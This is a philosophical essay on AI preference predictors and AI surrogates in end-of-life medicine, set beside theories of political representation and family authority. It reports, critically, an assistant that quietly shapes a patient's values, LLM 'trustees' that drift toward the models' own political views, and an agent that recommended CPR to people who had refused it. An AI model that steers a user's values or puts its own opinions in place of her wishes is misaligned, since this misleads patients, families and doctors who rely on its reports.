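The reply defeats the placebo argument, but none of the examples shows that acting on an inference from someone's emails respects her autonomy. In a later response, quoted in Marchegiani's *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), Annoni asks only that the patient expressed the preference through "some specific act of self-determination". Someone who signs a directive, donates tissue or accepts a prescription has performed such an act. An unconscious stranger in an emergency department hasn't, but doctors can justify treating him by his interests. *Artificial Intelligence and Delegated Decision-Making* makes the same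 distinction as Annoni, arguing that even very accurate predictions "reconstruct probabilities, not authorship".

Huang and Cong cite Buchanan and Brock's distinction between two kinds of value in letting people decide. It has instrumental value, because people usually know best what is good for them, and it also has value in itself. A correct prediction can secure much of the instrumental value. If software correctly predicts that a man prefers apples and a friend brings him one, he gets the fruit he would have picked, but he hasn't made the choice himself, however accurate the software is.

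Annoni agrees with Earp and colleagues that a P4 could honour a patient's unique identity and relieve her relatives of some of the burden. They disagree about how much a prediction should count for. If Annoni is right, doctors who learn that Ruth would probably have refused a ventilator have a reason to withhold it, but the prediction does not count as a refusal from her.

### Having reasons and imitating them

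A prediction might deserve more weight if the software had followed the patient's own reasoning to reach it. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, argue that a language model can't do this. Even if a P4 were accurate, they say, respecting someone's autonomy would mean understanding and applying the reasons behind her preferences, which takes rich experience of her life and relationships. They cite evidence that models sometimes take opposite positions when the wording of a question changes. No hospital would rely on a brother whose answer about life support depended on how the doctor phrased the question. They also don't think that giving relatives the final word would help, because few relatives would dare to contradict software with a better record than their own. Still, they wanted the idea tested, and they later helped to build the Swiss CPR predictor.

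Earp and colleagues answered in 2026 that "understanding" can mean handling reasons competently, which a P4 might do, or consciously grasping them, which it probably can't. They doubt that it needs to do either. If a grandfather wants no treatment when he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, his family can use that information without knowing why. Relatives' poor accuracy in predicting patients' wishes suggests that they don't often have access to a patient's reasoning either.

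The grandfather example works because his preference already covers the situation. If his chance is 30%, or if he is awake but no longer recognises his children, the family needs to know why he set his limit where he did. Earp and colleagues point out that a P4 could also provide reasons for people to check, as in their example of John's email about his friend's father. However, the responses from Basu's models acknowledged patients' values, but the recommendations barely changed to reflect them, so a model's stated reason may have had little to do with its prediction.

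### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani objected that a P4 is unnecessary where a patient left good evidence and unhelpful where they didn't. On her argument, a P4 should predict what the patient would have chosen and base that prediction on beliefs and values the patient expressed. It can do both only if the patient's records contain those beliefs and values. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training. It then does the same job as a P3 while appearing to speak for the individual, perhaps in the patient's own style.

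Her example is Alice, who is unconscious with brain damage after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. Marchegiani considers three sets of records:

- **A clear statement.** A month earlier, Alice told a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and on a machine. The P4 correctly predicts a refusal. But the message is better evidence than the prediction, because it shows when she said this, to whom, and how seriously.
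- **Nothing relevant.** The P4 reports that she would want life support, and sounds just as sure.
- **Conflicting statements.** For years Alice repeated her church's teaching that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin. Recently she told a friend that she had doubts, but she hid them from her family. A P4 will tend to reproduce the view that appears more often.

The last case is close to Ruth's, since her emails and her conversations conflict.

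Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a "patient preference retriever". It would search Alice's records by meaning, return her own words with their date and source, and sort them into evidence for and against the treatment for her family and doctors to weigh. Marchegiani admits that this exposes more of Alice's private life, and other people's, than a prediction would. It may also leave the family with conflicting evidence, but Marchegiani prefers that to a single answer that hides the conflict.

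Earp and colleagues don't respond to Marchegiani in their 2026 paper, because the journal had accepted it before hers appeared. But their point that a P4 could analyse far more material than any relative remembers could be the start of a reply. Marchegiani concedes that a P4's accuracy without direct evidence is an empirical question. She would want researchers to compare it with a retriever as well as with relatives, and she thinks it would need to be much more accurate to make up for being less transparent.

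Her dilemma is weakest where a patient left many slight hints. Suppose Alice left ten passing remarks, each 1.3 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse life support as from someone who would accept it. If the two were equally likely to begin with, a single remark raises the probability that she would refuse to only 57%. If the remarks are independent, all ten together raise it to

$$\frac{1.3^{10}}{1.3^{10} + 1} \approx 93\%$$

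Real remarks overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but a P4 that added them up correctly might be neither unnecessary nor unhelpful.

Marchegiani could reply that the figure of 1.3 must come from how other people who make such remarks tend to choose, which is population evidence again. That is true, but relatives also interpret a remark partly by what people usually mean by it, and so does her retriever. Its sample output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as a sign that she might refuse life support, and her comment that faith is a big part of who she is as a sign that she might want it. Both inferences rest on generalisations about donors and believers. The retriever's advantage is that Alice's family can see these generalisations and reject them. A system that made predictions but displayed the passages behind them would keep some of that advantage.

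### Authenticity and the endorsed life

Before Annoni, Brudney (2009) also denied that substituted judgment rests on respect for autonomy. In *Beyond Autonomy and Best Interests*, he argued that asking "What would the patient choose?" matters for the sake of a different value, authenticity. Phillips and Wendler quote his discussion of Bill, who needs a surrogate because he can't competently exercise his will. Nobody can defer to Bill's will, but a surrogate can keep his life coherent by making the choice that fits how he has lived.

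A correct prediction therefore has moral weight for Brudney, but less than a decision would. If Bill's way of living rested on false beliefs or bad reasoning, his best interests may come first, and sometimes his family's interests could decide the matter. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German physicians, suggests that a similar division may explain some of their disagreement about predictors. Prediction looks futile to doctors who equate autonomy with making one's own decisions, but useful to those who equate it with authenticity. The survey adds that the first group should find human surrogates equally futile.

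Phillips and Wendler agree that Bill's liberty is no longer at stake, but object that a person may not have led the life he wanted. They describe a man who loved his family but became angry under the stress of medical decisions, ignored his family's interests, and apologised afterwards. A surrogate who predicts his choice, or who continues the life he led, would ignore the family too. On their "endorsed life" approach, the surrogate picks the option that best promotes the life the patient valued for himself, and so takes the family into account.

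The approach also applies to a patient who always refused injections and now needs intravenous antibiotics. If her religion forbade invasive procedures, her surrogate has a strong reason to refuse. If she was merely afraid of needles, a fear she regretted and thought baseless, the surrogate can accept the antibiotics. It matters that the regret was hers, because otherwise a surrogate could dismiss any inconvenient refusal as a phobia.

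Even a correct prediction of what a patient would have chosen can be the wrong guide. Earp and colleagues accept this in their 2026 paper, and want the P4 to identify treatments that fit a patient's deeper values, even where fear or weakness of will would have led her to choose differently. That aim is sensible, but it makes the P4 harder to test, because they would still check it mainly against the choices that competent people state in hypothetical scenarios. If fear made a woman refuse a treatment that fit her deeper values, a P4 that accepted it on her behalf would be scored as wrong.

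### When there was no settled preference

These views differ most over patients who had no settled preference, perhaps a quarter to a third of those in the default experiments. If respecting autonomy means matching a preference, a surrogate for these patients has nothing to match and should turn to their best interests, regardless of any prediction.

Earp and colleagues recognise that we sometimes cannot tell from any record what a patient wanted, and they recommend using the best approximation available. This is good advice when the patient had a view that nobody can discover, but if she had no view, there is nothing to approximate.

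It matters less to Annoni that the patient had no preference, because if she never made a decision, there is none to respect, whatever she would have preferred. Starke and Jox would find no reasoning of hers about the treatment that could be applied. Brudney's view gives a surrogate more guidance, because someone who never thought about ventilators still lived in a certain way, and one option may continue that life better than the other.

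Phillips and Wendler expect that even this will sometimes fail to pick out one option. The life a person values usually doesn't determine which of five favourite restaurants she should go to. Others should respect whatever she picks while she can choose, but once she can't, Phillips and Wendler see no value for her in working out what she would have picked arbitrarily. Her surrogate may take any option that fits the life she endorsed, and may find some relief in knowing there was no single right answer. A predictor built on this view would sometimes have to return more than one acceptable option.

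### An AI that interviewed the person

An AI that questions a patient doesn't have to rely on what she happened to write. Earp and colleagues suggest basing a P4 on a long interview about medical values. They follow the example of the interview study in which researchers gave language models interviews with 1,052 people and tested whether the models could answer survey questions as each person had. The models scored about 85% relative to how often people repeated their own answers, so if people repeated 80% of their answers, the models would have matched 68%. The survey covered general social attitudes, so medical choices might be harder or easier to predict. McFarland (2025), in *AI-powered psychotherapy as a model for improving disclosure and substitute judgment*, adds that patients are more willing to disclose personal information to AI systems. If so, an interview might draw out things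 that relatives never heard. That would give the P4 better evidence, but it wouldn't meet Annoni's demand for a decision.

Marchegiani thinks her dilemma applies especially to a P4 built on explicit answers. If a patient has already said which treatments she would want, her family can read what she said, and she could have spent the time writing an advance directive. This is convincing for the questions the patient answered, but less so for a situation that nobody raised, where someone or something has to extend her answers. Marchegiani's complaint that training strips away context is also weaker here. As she notes, the models in the study were given the transcript as input rather than trained on it, so they could take the interviewer's questions into account.

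Marchegiani's dilemma takes the evidence of a person's preferences as given, but an assistant that interviews her helps produce that evidence. If Ruth had no view about ventilators when she first spoke to her assistant, a P4 would have been unhelpful then, because her records held nothing for it to find. After two years of conversations, they hold a great deal, and Marchegiani would now call the P4 unnecessary. On this account, the assistant was useful for its questions and not for its predictions, but those questions could also have influenced her. A retriever would therefore need to show what the assistant said just before each of Ruth's statements, because returning only her side of the conversations would hide any such influence.

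The result of Annoni's test would depend on what Ruth did in those conversations. Marchegiani describes a patient who discusses organ donation at length with a friend by text message and concludes that they want to be a donor. She counts this as a genuine act of self-determination. If Ruth ended a chat by saying that she had decided against a ventilator and wanted her doctors to know, they would have her decision and would not need a prediction. If she said only that independence mattered more to her than extra months of life, they would still have to work out whether she would want a ventilator.

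## Can a representative help create what it represents?

Ruth's assistant may have helped to form the priority it now reports. Politicians are often in the same position. A politician who has talked about immigration for years may have raised voters' concern about it, which he can then cite as his reason for acting. Political theorists disagree about whether he is representing those voters, and some think that all representatives shape the people they speak for.

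### Acting for people who can judge

Much of the debate starts from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which separates several senses of the word. An assembly can represent a country by resembling it, with the right shares of women or farmers, and a flag can represent it as a symbol. Pitkin thought politics needed a more active kind of representation, which she defined as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". By this standard, the accuracy tests for AI surrogates measure only part of what matters, because a predictor that matches a patient's answers only resembles the patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin held that representation by resemblance leaves no room for accountability.

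Serving people's interests can conflict with following their wishes. A delegate follows constituents' expressed wishes, while a trustee follows his own judgement about what is best. James Madison is most associated with the delegate role. Edmund Burke defended the trustee role in 1774, telling the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrifices his judgement to their opinion "betrays, instead of serving you". Pitkin thought both sides were right, because the representative must really act, but the represented must in some sense be acting through him. She concluded that he should promote their interest, treat them as capable of action and judgement, and act in a way they don't object to. He needn't consult them about everything, but their wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant".

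A surrogate who uses substituted judgment seems to act like a delegate, and one who uses best interests like a trustee, though a delegate has instructions and Ruth's doctors have none about ventilators. Andrew Rehfeld argues that the two labels conflate three questions: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgement they rely on, and how far they respond to sanctions such as losing office. Burke's trustee aimed at the good of the whole nation, whereas a surrogate of either kind should aim at the patient's. An AI surrogate could rely on Ruth's judgement about what matters and on her doctors' judgement about her chances, and still face no sanction from her whatever it reported.

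### Language models as delegates and trustees

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested language models in each role. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters, and four models then voted on fifteen policies on these people's behalf. Experts have no consensus on ten of the policies, including abortion and immigration, but expert opinion is fairly settled on the other five, such as school vaccination and limits on carbon emissions. Each policy appeared in two opposite wordings.

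As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how well the person would fare, from 0 to 100, if the policy passed and if it failed. In one version it gave separate scores for the short and the long term, and the researchers combined them:

$$U = \alpha\, u_{\text{short}} + (1-\alpha)\, u_{\text{long}}$$

where α is the weight on the short term. The trustee voted for whichever outcome had the higher total. Another version used scores for six successive five-year periods.

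One of the imaginary voters is Maria, a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scored the policy's passing at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and its failing at 75 and 50. Passing has the higher weighted total when α, the weight on the short term, is below 0.5, so in that case the trustee votes against Maria's predicted wishes.

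The researchers also asked each model for its own view, with no voter in mind. The table shows the share of votes on contested policies that matched that view. The trustee's scores are weighted heavily towards the long term.

| Model | As delegate | As trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Support for increasing immigration, which the models themselves favoured, rose from 59% to 92%. On the settled issues, trustees generally moved towards the experts' views. For example, support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was the exception. It agreed with experts slightly less often as a trustee, partly because its answers on genetically modified food and tariffs changed with the wording.

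The change varied widely across voters. On contested policies, votes cast on behalf of Republican voters matched the model's view 19% of the time when the model acted as a delegate and 62% when it acted as a trustee. For Democratic voters, the figure fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. Votes cast on behalf of people earning under $50,000 changed much more than those for people earning over $100,000.

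Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off in which trustees make better-informed choices on settled questions but more biased ones on contested questions. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that trustees merely drift towards the model's own opinion. On the settled issues, the models' own views almost always matched the experts', so this drift would have produced both results. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to test issues on which a model disagrees with the experts.

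The trustee's scores may also leave out part of what a person cares about. GPT-4o predicted that Margaret, another imaginary Republican, would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scored the pension as better for her in both the short and long term, so no choice of α could produce a vote against it. The scores reflect her finances, but hardly her belief that people should provide for themselves. People do vote against their financial interest on principle.

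Because the voters were imaginary, nobody could check whether the delegates predicted them correctly or whether the trustees served them well. Some of the gap for Republicans may come from delegates that exaggerated how Republicans vote. Still, the results are a warning about trustees in medicine. A trustee could use doctors' expertise about Ruth's chances on a ventilator. But no expert can say how many months of life independence is worth, and the models' own views affected the results on this kind of question.

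### A claim and its audience

In *The Representative Claim*, Saward (2006) objects that delegates and trustees both need a fixed, knowable set of interests to work from. In his view, interests have to be "read in" more than "read off", because would-be representatives always portray the people they speak for in one way rather than another. He therefore treats representation as a claim that someone makes and others accept or reject. Such a claim has five parts, shown here for a member of parliament and for Ruth's assistant.

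| Part | Member of parliament | Ruth's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Maker, who puts the claim forward | The politician or her party | The assistant, or the company behind it |
| Subject, offered as the representative | The politician | The assistant |
| Object, the picture of the represented | Hard-working families worried about prices | A woman who puts independence before extra months |
| Referent, the actual people | Everyone in the district | Ruth, including whatever the picture omits |
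| Audience, to whom the claim is made | The voters | Ruth at first, and later her doctors |

The difference between object and referent matters most for Ruth. Saward compares the object to a Rembrandt self-portrait, which is not Rembrandt himself. The portrait may be good, but the painter chose what to show. Claim-makers also build their pictures from phrases an audience will recognise. "Independence" is one of these, which helps explain how ACPAgent could attribute it to someone who had never mentioned it.

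A representative's claims about people can fail. In the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard described the public as deeply worried about immigration, but too few voters accepted this description. People can also "read back" a claim by asking who the politician is to tell them what they want. But a claim may silence the people it describes if audiences listen to the representative instead of them.

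The philosopher Wendy Salkin adds that audiences can turn someone into an informal representative without anyone's authorisation, for instance by treating them as a credible source on what a group wants. She writes about groups, but Ruth's doctors do something similar when they ask the assistant about her. By asking, they give it influence over the decision, although Ruth never gave it authority.

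All of this is compatible with Ruth having had values before the assistant described them. The political philosopher Thomas Fossen distinguishes two senses of representation, acting for someone and portraying someone as something. This distinction lets him hold that those represented exist before anyone represents them and are also partly formed by being represented. His view fits Ruth's case if the conversations changed only how she ranked a concern she already had.

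### Forming a constituency

Saward mainly wants to explain how representation works, whereas Lisa Disch asks when it is legitimate. *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (Disch 2011) starts from research showing that people's political preferences depend on context, much as the gambling and advance directive experiments found for other choices. If representatives are supposed to respond to preferences that citizens already hold, these findings seem to show that citizens aren't capable of democracy. Disch thinks the problem is this expectation rather than the citizens. She argues that representatives mobilise people and, in doing so, help to form the interests they answer to. *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox* (Disch 2012) uses the term "constituency paradox" for the puzzle that legislators help to create the interests they claim merely to represent.

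Helping to create a constituency does not necessarily mean controlling it. *Representation as Proposition* (Hayat, 2019) recounts how France's provisional government of 1848 set up a commission to represent the workers of Paris, hoping that they would discuss reforms instead of demonstrating. The commission gave workers a single official voice, which its members promptly used against the government's plan by refusing to sit until their demands were met. This led to the first social legislation in modern France. The members then began settling workplace disputes themselves. The workers thus used the commission to challenge the government's portrayal of them as a peacefully deliberating class.

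But a politician could frighten people about an invented threat, promise to deal with it, and then truthfully say that he was responding to their wishes. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called speaking for people like this "usurpatory ventriloquism". In *Constructivist Representation and Democracy*, Ballacci describes a deadlock in which constructivists seem to confirm the old elitist argument that voters' preferences can't be understood apart from the manoeuvres of elites. A company whose AI assistant had talked thousands of patients into cheaper care could excuse this by saying that all representatives shape the people they represent.

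The constructivists reply that a match between representative and represented was never a good test. Disch proposes judging legitimacy by "reflexivity", the degree to which the whole system of representation encourages people to contest what others say on their behalf. Bryan Garsten similarly argues that a chief purpose of representative government is to multiply and challenge claims to represent the people. Under these tests, the frightening politician's success does little to show that he is legitimate if he has shut down the newspapers, and more if opponents have had a fair chance to expose him.

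Hayat thinks that even the absence of objections isn't enough. He notes that Pitkin had already criticised theories that measure representation by how satisfied people are with their leaders, saying that at the extreme they become "the fascist theory of representation". He is suspicious of undisputed agreement because it may mean that some people have no way to be heard. He gives the example of the early American women's movement, whose apparent unity concealed a disagreement because, as bell hooks argued, it had treated white women's experience as every woman's.

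An advantage of this reply is that we can often see whether rivals are free to speak and whether people ever say no, while nobody can trace which of a voter's opinions came from politicians. But *Constituency Deliberation* argues that we can't distinguish legitimate education from illegitimate manipulation by observation, and that neither competition between elites nor popular contestation makes representation legitimate. Contestation can fail because every rival may share the same mistaken picture, or because a representative who shapes what people want may also shape what they think is worth objecting to. It therefore works better as a safeguard that makes some errors easier to catch than as proof that none remain.

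### Agents that interview people and argue for them

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, built a system in which an AI agent interviews each person and then speaks for them in a discussion with the other agents. A separate agent drafts the policy. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, hope this could bring more people into decisions that are too technical or too numerous for them to follow.

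In the main experiment, 746 Americans took part in three processes in random order. Each process divided a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic, such as limits on government surveillance and people's ownership of their data.

- **Direct discussion.** The person argued with four AI agents, each playing an imaginary member of the public.
- **Pluralistic agents.** An agent interviewed the person and took their place in the discussion.
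- **Single AI.** One system interviewed the person and wrote the policy alone, using mock interviews for everyone else.

Participants gave the three an average of 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of 10 for satisfaction. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents recovered 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches the results of a questionnaire that people filled in after each process. On the simple ten-point rating, the same calculation gives

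$$\frac{6.9 - 6.1}{7.6 - 6.1} \approx 53\%$$

so how nearly an agent replaces taking part depends on how one asks. On fairness, the remaining difference between agents and direct discussion was too small to be statistically significant.

Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, but their accuracy ratings explained almost none of their preference for taking part themselves. One participant praised an agent for reflecting their priorities, while another felt they had "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". This suggests that people want something from speaking for themselves that accurate representation doesn't provide, though the study doesn't identify what.

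People's own preferred budgets also shifted during all three processes, by an average of 13.9 percentage points when agents spoke for them and 15.4 when they spoke for themselves. Without a comparison group that only answered twice, we can't tell how much of this was influence and how much was people answering slightly differently the second time. But if people did change their minds, an agent that had interviewed someone at the start was arguing for a view the person no longer quite held by the end.

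Experiments with simulated people showed how easily discussions between agents could become unfair. In nearly 6,000 discussions, the final budget was closer to a person's own when they told their agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or state its preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later had more influence, as did agents built on Claude Opus 5. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference. So someone who knew how to instruct an agent could move the policy towards their view without having better reasons. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

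An earlier trial is even more relevant to the constructivists' test. When agents drafted policies in ordinary prose, they agreed at the first opportunity in all 1,000 discussions. The researchers then had the agents divide a budget instead, which forced them to disagree because more money for one priority meant less for another. Hayat would find the easy agreement in the earlier trial suspicious. Having several AI representatives deliberate together doesn't guarantee that any of them will challenge the others.

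### One person and one AI

In some ways, Ruth could contest her assistant's claims more easily than a voter can contest a politician's. She could reply to every sentence instead of waiting years for an election. People do say no to AI proxies, as ACPAgent's users did in about half of the cases where it contradicted them.

But a person can reject a claim only if someone makes it. A politician who says that voters are worried about immigration makes a claim they can deny. The steering assistant made no such claim to Ruth. Each of its questions was harmless, but together they built a picture of her that she may never have seen. If the assistant had told her that she seemed to put independence above a longer life, she could have disputed it.

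Ruth also heard no one argue against the assistant. Voters hear a politician's opponents, read hostile newspapers and argue with neighbours who have heard the same speech. The assistant spoke to her in private, so nobody else could point out what it had left out. An assistant could offer objections to its own account, but it would be choosing which objections to include.

A second assistant would help only if it made different mistakes. Suppose that each reviewer of the assistant's picture of Ruth has a 30% chance of noticing that it is wrong. The chance that at least one of five independent reviewers notices is

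$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

but if all five are copies of the same system and always miss the same things, it is still 30%. Fell's co-designed agents, which erred in the same direction for different people, suggest that this is a realistic worry.

Political contestation is also informative in a way that Ruth's can't be, because millions of people may hear the same claim. If a third of them reject it, their refusal shows that the claim was open to challenge. The assistant described only Ruth, so if she agreed with its description, there is no dissenting group to compare her with.

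### When the person can no longer object

Pitkin's account applies to people we can regard as capable of action and judgement. Taken literally, it implies that once Ruth loses capacity, others can look after her but can't represent her. On a looser reading, based on Pitkin's remark that wishes need only be potentially there, whether someone represents Ruth depends on whether she would object if she could. Substituted judgment depends on the same uncertain question. On either reading, her silence in a hospital bed can't count as a failure to object.

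The constructivists' test still has some use, because the doctors can apply it to the two years when Ruth was capable. Suppose the record shows that she told the assistant it was wrong about how much she wanted her family involved, and that it changed its account. If she then read its statement about independence and didn't correct it, that is some evidence that she agreed. If she never corrected anything, the assistant may have understood her perfectly, or she may have been going along with it.

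However, the doctors are hearing that Ruth would refuse a ventilator, a claim nobody ever put to her. She accepted, at most, an account of her values. Even if that account had been thoroughly contested, the inference from her values to refusing a ventilator would remain untested by Ruth, the one person entitled to reject it.

Other people can contest the account on Ruth's behalf. A friend might remember her saying the opposite, and her family could produce the old emails. The doctors would then at least hear rival accounts, which could easily expose a mistake. But in Hayat's version of the test, the people being represented should play the main part in disputing what others say about them, and Ruth would take no part in this dispute.

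## Do human surrogates have a standing that an AI lacks?

The friends and relatives who could dispute the assistant's account of Ruth have influenced her too. Suppose she has a daughter who visited every week during the same two years, dreaded seeing her mother on machines, and often praised her for managing on her own. If the daughter tells the doctors that Ruth put independence first, she is also reporting a value she helped to form. Her report has the same weakness as the assistant's when used as evidence of what Ruth would have valued without that influence. It may even be weaker, because Ruth would have found it harder to disappoint her daughter than to ignore the assistant.

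Most people would probably still let the daughter decide but hesitate to let the assistant. One explanation is that the daughter's influence was more open. Ruth knew what her daughter was afraid of and could allow for it, and she had been influencing her daughter for decades in return. But the husband of the deferential wife may have influenced her more than any assistant could, without her noticing. So if relatives have a special standing, it can't be because their influence is always harmless.

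### Authority from a shared life

On one view, relatives have authority because of what they know. In *The Different Moral Bases of Patient and Surrogate Decision‐Making* (2018), Brudney thinks a surrogate is entitled to decide because she knows the patient better than the medical staff do, and that she loses this entitlement if she does not know the patient better. A machine that knew Ruth better than her daughter did would then seem to have the stronger claim.

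The philosophers Hilde Lindemann and James Lindemann Nelson argue that a surrogate's authority comes from their relationship with the patient. They reject two assumptions behind preference predictors. The first is that knowing a person means knowing which treatment she would choose. A husband can know his wife intimately and have no idea whether she would accept a feeding tube, perhaps because she never thought about it. The second is that a good decision must reproduce the patient's own choice. If they are right, using a predictor holds relatives to the wrong standard and could add to their distress.

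Brock (1996), in *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates*, describes their earlier argument that families form people's identities and help sustain them through illness. In one of their cases, a man chose his cousin as his surrogate because she was a lawyer. His wife, who had lived with him for 35 years, was deeply hurt. Her sense of rejection would be harder to explain if a surrogate's only role were to make accurate decisions.

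But the cousin had the right to decide, because the man had appointed her. So a relationship can make someone the natural surrogate without entitling them to overrule the patient's own choice. Brock treats family life as one of six grounds for a surrogate's authority. The table applies these grounds to Ruth's daughter and her assistant.

| Ground | Daughter | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The law appoints the surrogate | Yes, where the law turns to the closest relative | Only if the law allowed it |
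| The patient chose the surrogate, or would have | If Ruth would have wanted her | If Ruth would have wanted it |
| The surrogate is likely to decide best | Usually, if they are close | Unproven |
| The decision affects the surrogate | Yes | No |
| Fairness requires considering the burden on others | Yes, especially if she cares for Ruth | No burden of its own |
| The family is a unit with its own responsibilities | Yes, if the family functions well | No |

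The daughter's clearest advantages are in the last three rows, which are also the most controversial grounds. They let a surrogate consider her own interests as well as the patient's, while traditional medical ethics puts the patient first. Brock notes that competent patients are allowed to ignore the effects of their choices on their families, so it is hard to explain why those effects should count directly once a patient loses capacity.

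### When families fail

Lindemann and Nelson's view fits cases of estrangement well, because a brother who hasn't spoken to Ruth for thirty years no longer shares her life. Brock gives the example of gay men with AIDS, many of whom were closer to their partners than to their relatives, who had sometimes cut them off. In *Biologically-related or emotionally-connected*, Watson, Sheridan and colleagues (2014) similarly question legal rules that rank surrogates by kinship.

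Berger argues in *Marginally Represented Patients and the Moral Authority of Surrogates* that having a surrogate is a matter of degree, because most relationships are neither close nor completely broken. A patient whose only relative is a distant nephew has someone to sign the forms but may have little real representation. *Epistemic Burdens, Moral Intimacy, and Surrogate Decision Making* (2020) replies that the closeness Berger values depends on knowing what the patient wants and on some further feature. An AI might acquire that knowledge, so the dispute is about whether the further feature matters, and Lindemann and Nelson would say it matters most.

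Pressure within a family is a more serious problem for the view that a family's authority comes partly from forming a person's identity. On that view, a controlling husband might seem to have more authority than a respectful one. Brock avoids this by limiting the argument to families that function reasonably well. But to apply that limit, we have to ask whether the wife could disagree with her husband, see other people and change her mind. We could ask the same questions about an assistant's influence on its user.

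Hospitals also struggle to protect patients from bad surrogates. *Patient Information and Consent for Care in the Intensive Care Unit* warns that families may have undue influence over a patient. Pope (2010), in *Surrogate Selection*, finds that hospitals can increasingly replace surrogates who demand treatment that doctors advise against, but often can't show that these surrogates have exceeded their authority.

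Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, discusses Mr T, an 88-year-old Black man whose throat cancer has spread to his brain. He can't speak, and he has no family or friends to speak for him. He will probably die within weeks unless he gets a feeding tube and a surgical opening in his windpipe, which may let him live for up to six months. Sharadin suggests that if directives and surrogates have moral standing because they are directed at the patient's own preferences, a tool that predicts those preferences should have it too.

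Lindemann and Nelson's argument doesn't identify anyone who should decide for Mr T. A court could appoint a guardian who had never met him, and few people would deny her right to act. So a surrogate can have authority without having shared a life with the patient, and the lack of a shared life isn't enough to rule out an AI. But the guardian's authority comes from a legal appointment, and she is accountable for how she uses it. An accurate prediction about Mr T could help her decide, but it wouldn't give the predictor the authority to decide for him.

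### The case for replacing relatives

Hubbard and Greenblum (2020), in *Surrogates and Artificial Intelligence*, think that software should sometimes have sole authority to decide for a patient, in place of her relatives. Their proposal covers adults who once had capacity, have left enough data, and have neither appointed a surrogate nor written a directive about the treatment in question. Patients could opt out in advance. Hubbard and Greenblum judge surrogates by how well they know the patient and how faithfully they act on her preferences, and they expect software to do better on both.

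On the question of knowledge, Hubbard and Greenblum cite a study that predicted aspects of people's personalities from their Facebook likes. The algorithm needed 70 likes to outperform a friend, 150 to outperform a family member and 300 to outperform a spouse. But predicting that someone is agreeable is much easier than predicting whether she wants a ventilator. To link personality to treatment choices, Hubbard and Greenblum cite research on men with prostate cancer, which found associations between personality and preferences for end-of-life care. These associations don't show that software could predict any one man's choice.

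On faithfulness, they point out that relatives may be depressed, misunderstand the patient's condition, or mistake their own wishes for hers. Software can be free of these problems and still be unfaithful. ACPAgent, for example, recommended CPR to people who had just refused it.

They also consider the objection that overruling relatives would damage something valuable in family life. They reply that if this justified rejecting the software's answer, it would also justify overriding a competent patient whose choice upset her family, which is absurd. The comparison fails if Annoni is right that a prediction isn't a decision. We can then refuse to override Ruth's own choice for her daughter's sake and still let the daughter's role count against an estimate of what Ruth would have chosen.

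### A daughter and an assistant

Ruth's assistant may have a more complete record of her last two years than her daughter does. But the daughter's history with Ruth includes things the two of them did for each other. If Ruth once gave up a job to look after her daughter, the daughter knows that Ruth sacrificed some of her independence for her family, and she owes Ruth something in return. The assistant could store a description of the same events, but it wouldn't owe Ruth anything because of them.

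The daughter will also have to live with the decision, which gives her a strong reason to take care but can distort her judgement if she can't bear to let her mother go. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which a third of surrogates for intensive care patients developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, rising to nearly 82% among those who made end-of-life decisions. So being vulnerable to loss doesn't make someone a better judge. But the daughter is losing part of her own life too, which is a reason to include her even if software could predict Ruth's choice more accurately.

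Doctors can ask the daughter to explain her reasoning, tell her that she is wrong, and in extreme cases ask a court to replace her. An assistant can give reasons, but blaming it would achieve nothing, so a person or an organisation must be responsible. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a 2026 checklist for AI in palliative care, requires a named accountable owner and recommends that these tools support surrogates without replacing them. Earp and colleagues also want relatives and medical staff to remain responsible for the decision.

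That responsibility could become a formality. If the daughter signs whatever recommendation appears on the screen, she carries the blame for a decision she hardly made. Critics doubt that relatives would dare to contradict a P4, and worry that relatives will feel obliged to prove it wrong. Refolo and colleagues report the related concern that predictors could strengthen doctors' authority at the family's expense.

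Relatives can also have conflicts of interest. The daughter might inherit Ruth's house, or be exhausted from looking after her. An AI has no inheritance at stake, and Earp and colleagues suggest that when relatives disagree with its prediction, the discussion could expose financial or emotional motives. Brock wouldn't disqualify the daughter for having such interests, but he would if she failed to give proper weight to Ruth's needs. Ruth might also have wanted her daughter's exhaustion to count in the decision.

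The company behind an assistant can have interests too. Hubbard and Greenblum concede that a for-profit developer might steer the software towards expensive treatments. An insurer, or a hospital with a fixed budget, would have the opposite incentive. Ruth has no comparable reason to want their profits considered. Their interests are also harder to see, because people at the bedside may all know about the house without knowing how a company tuned its model.

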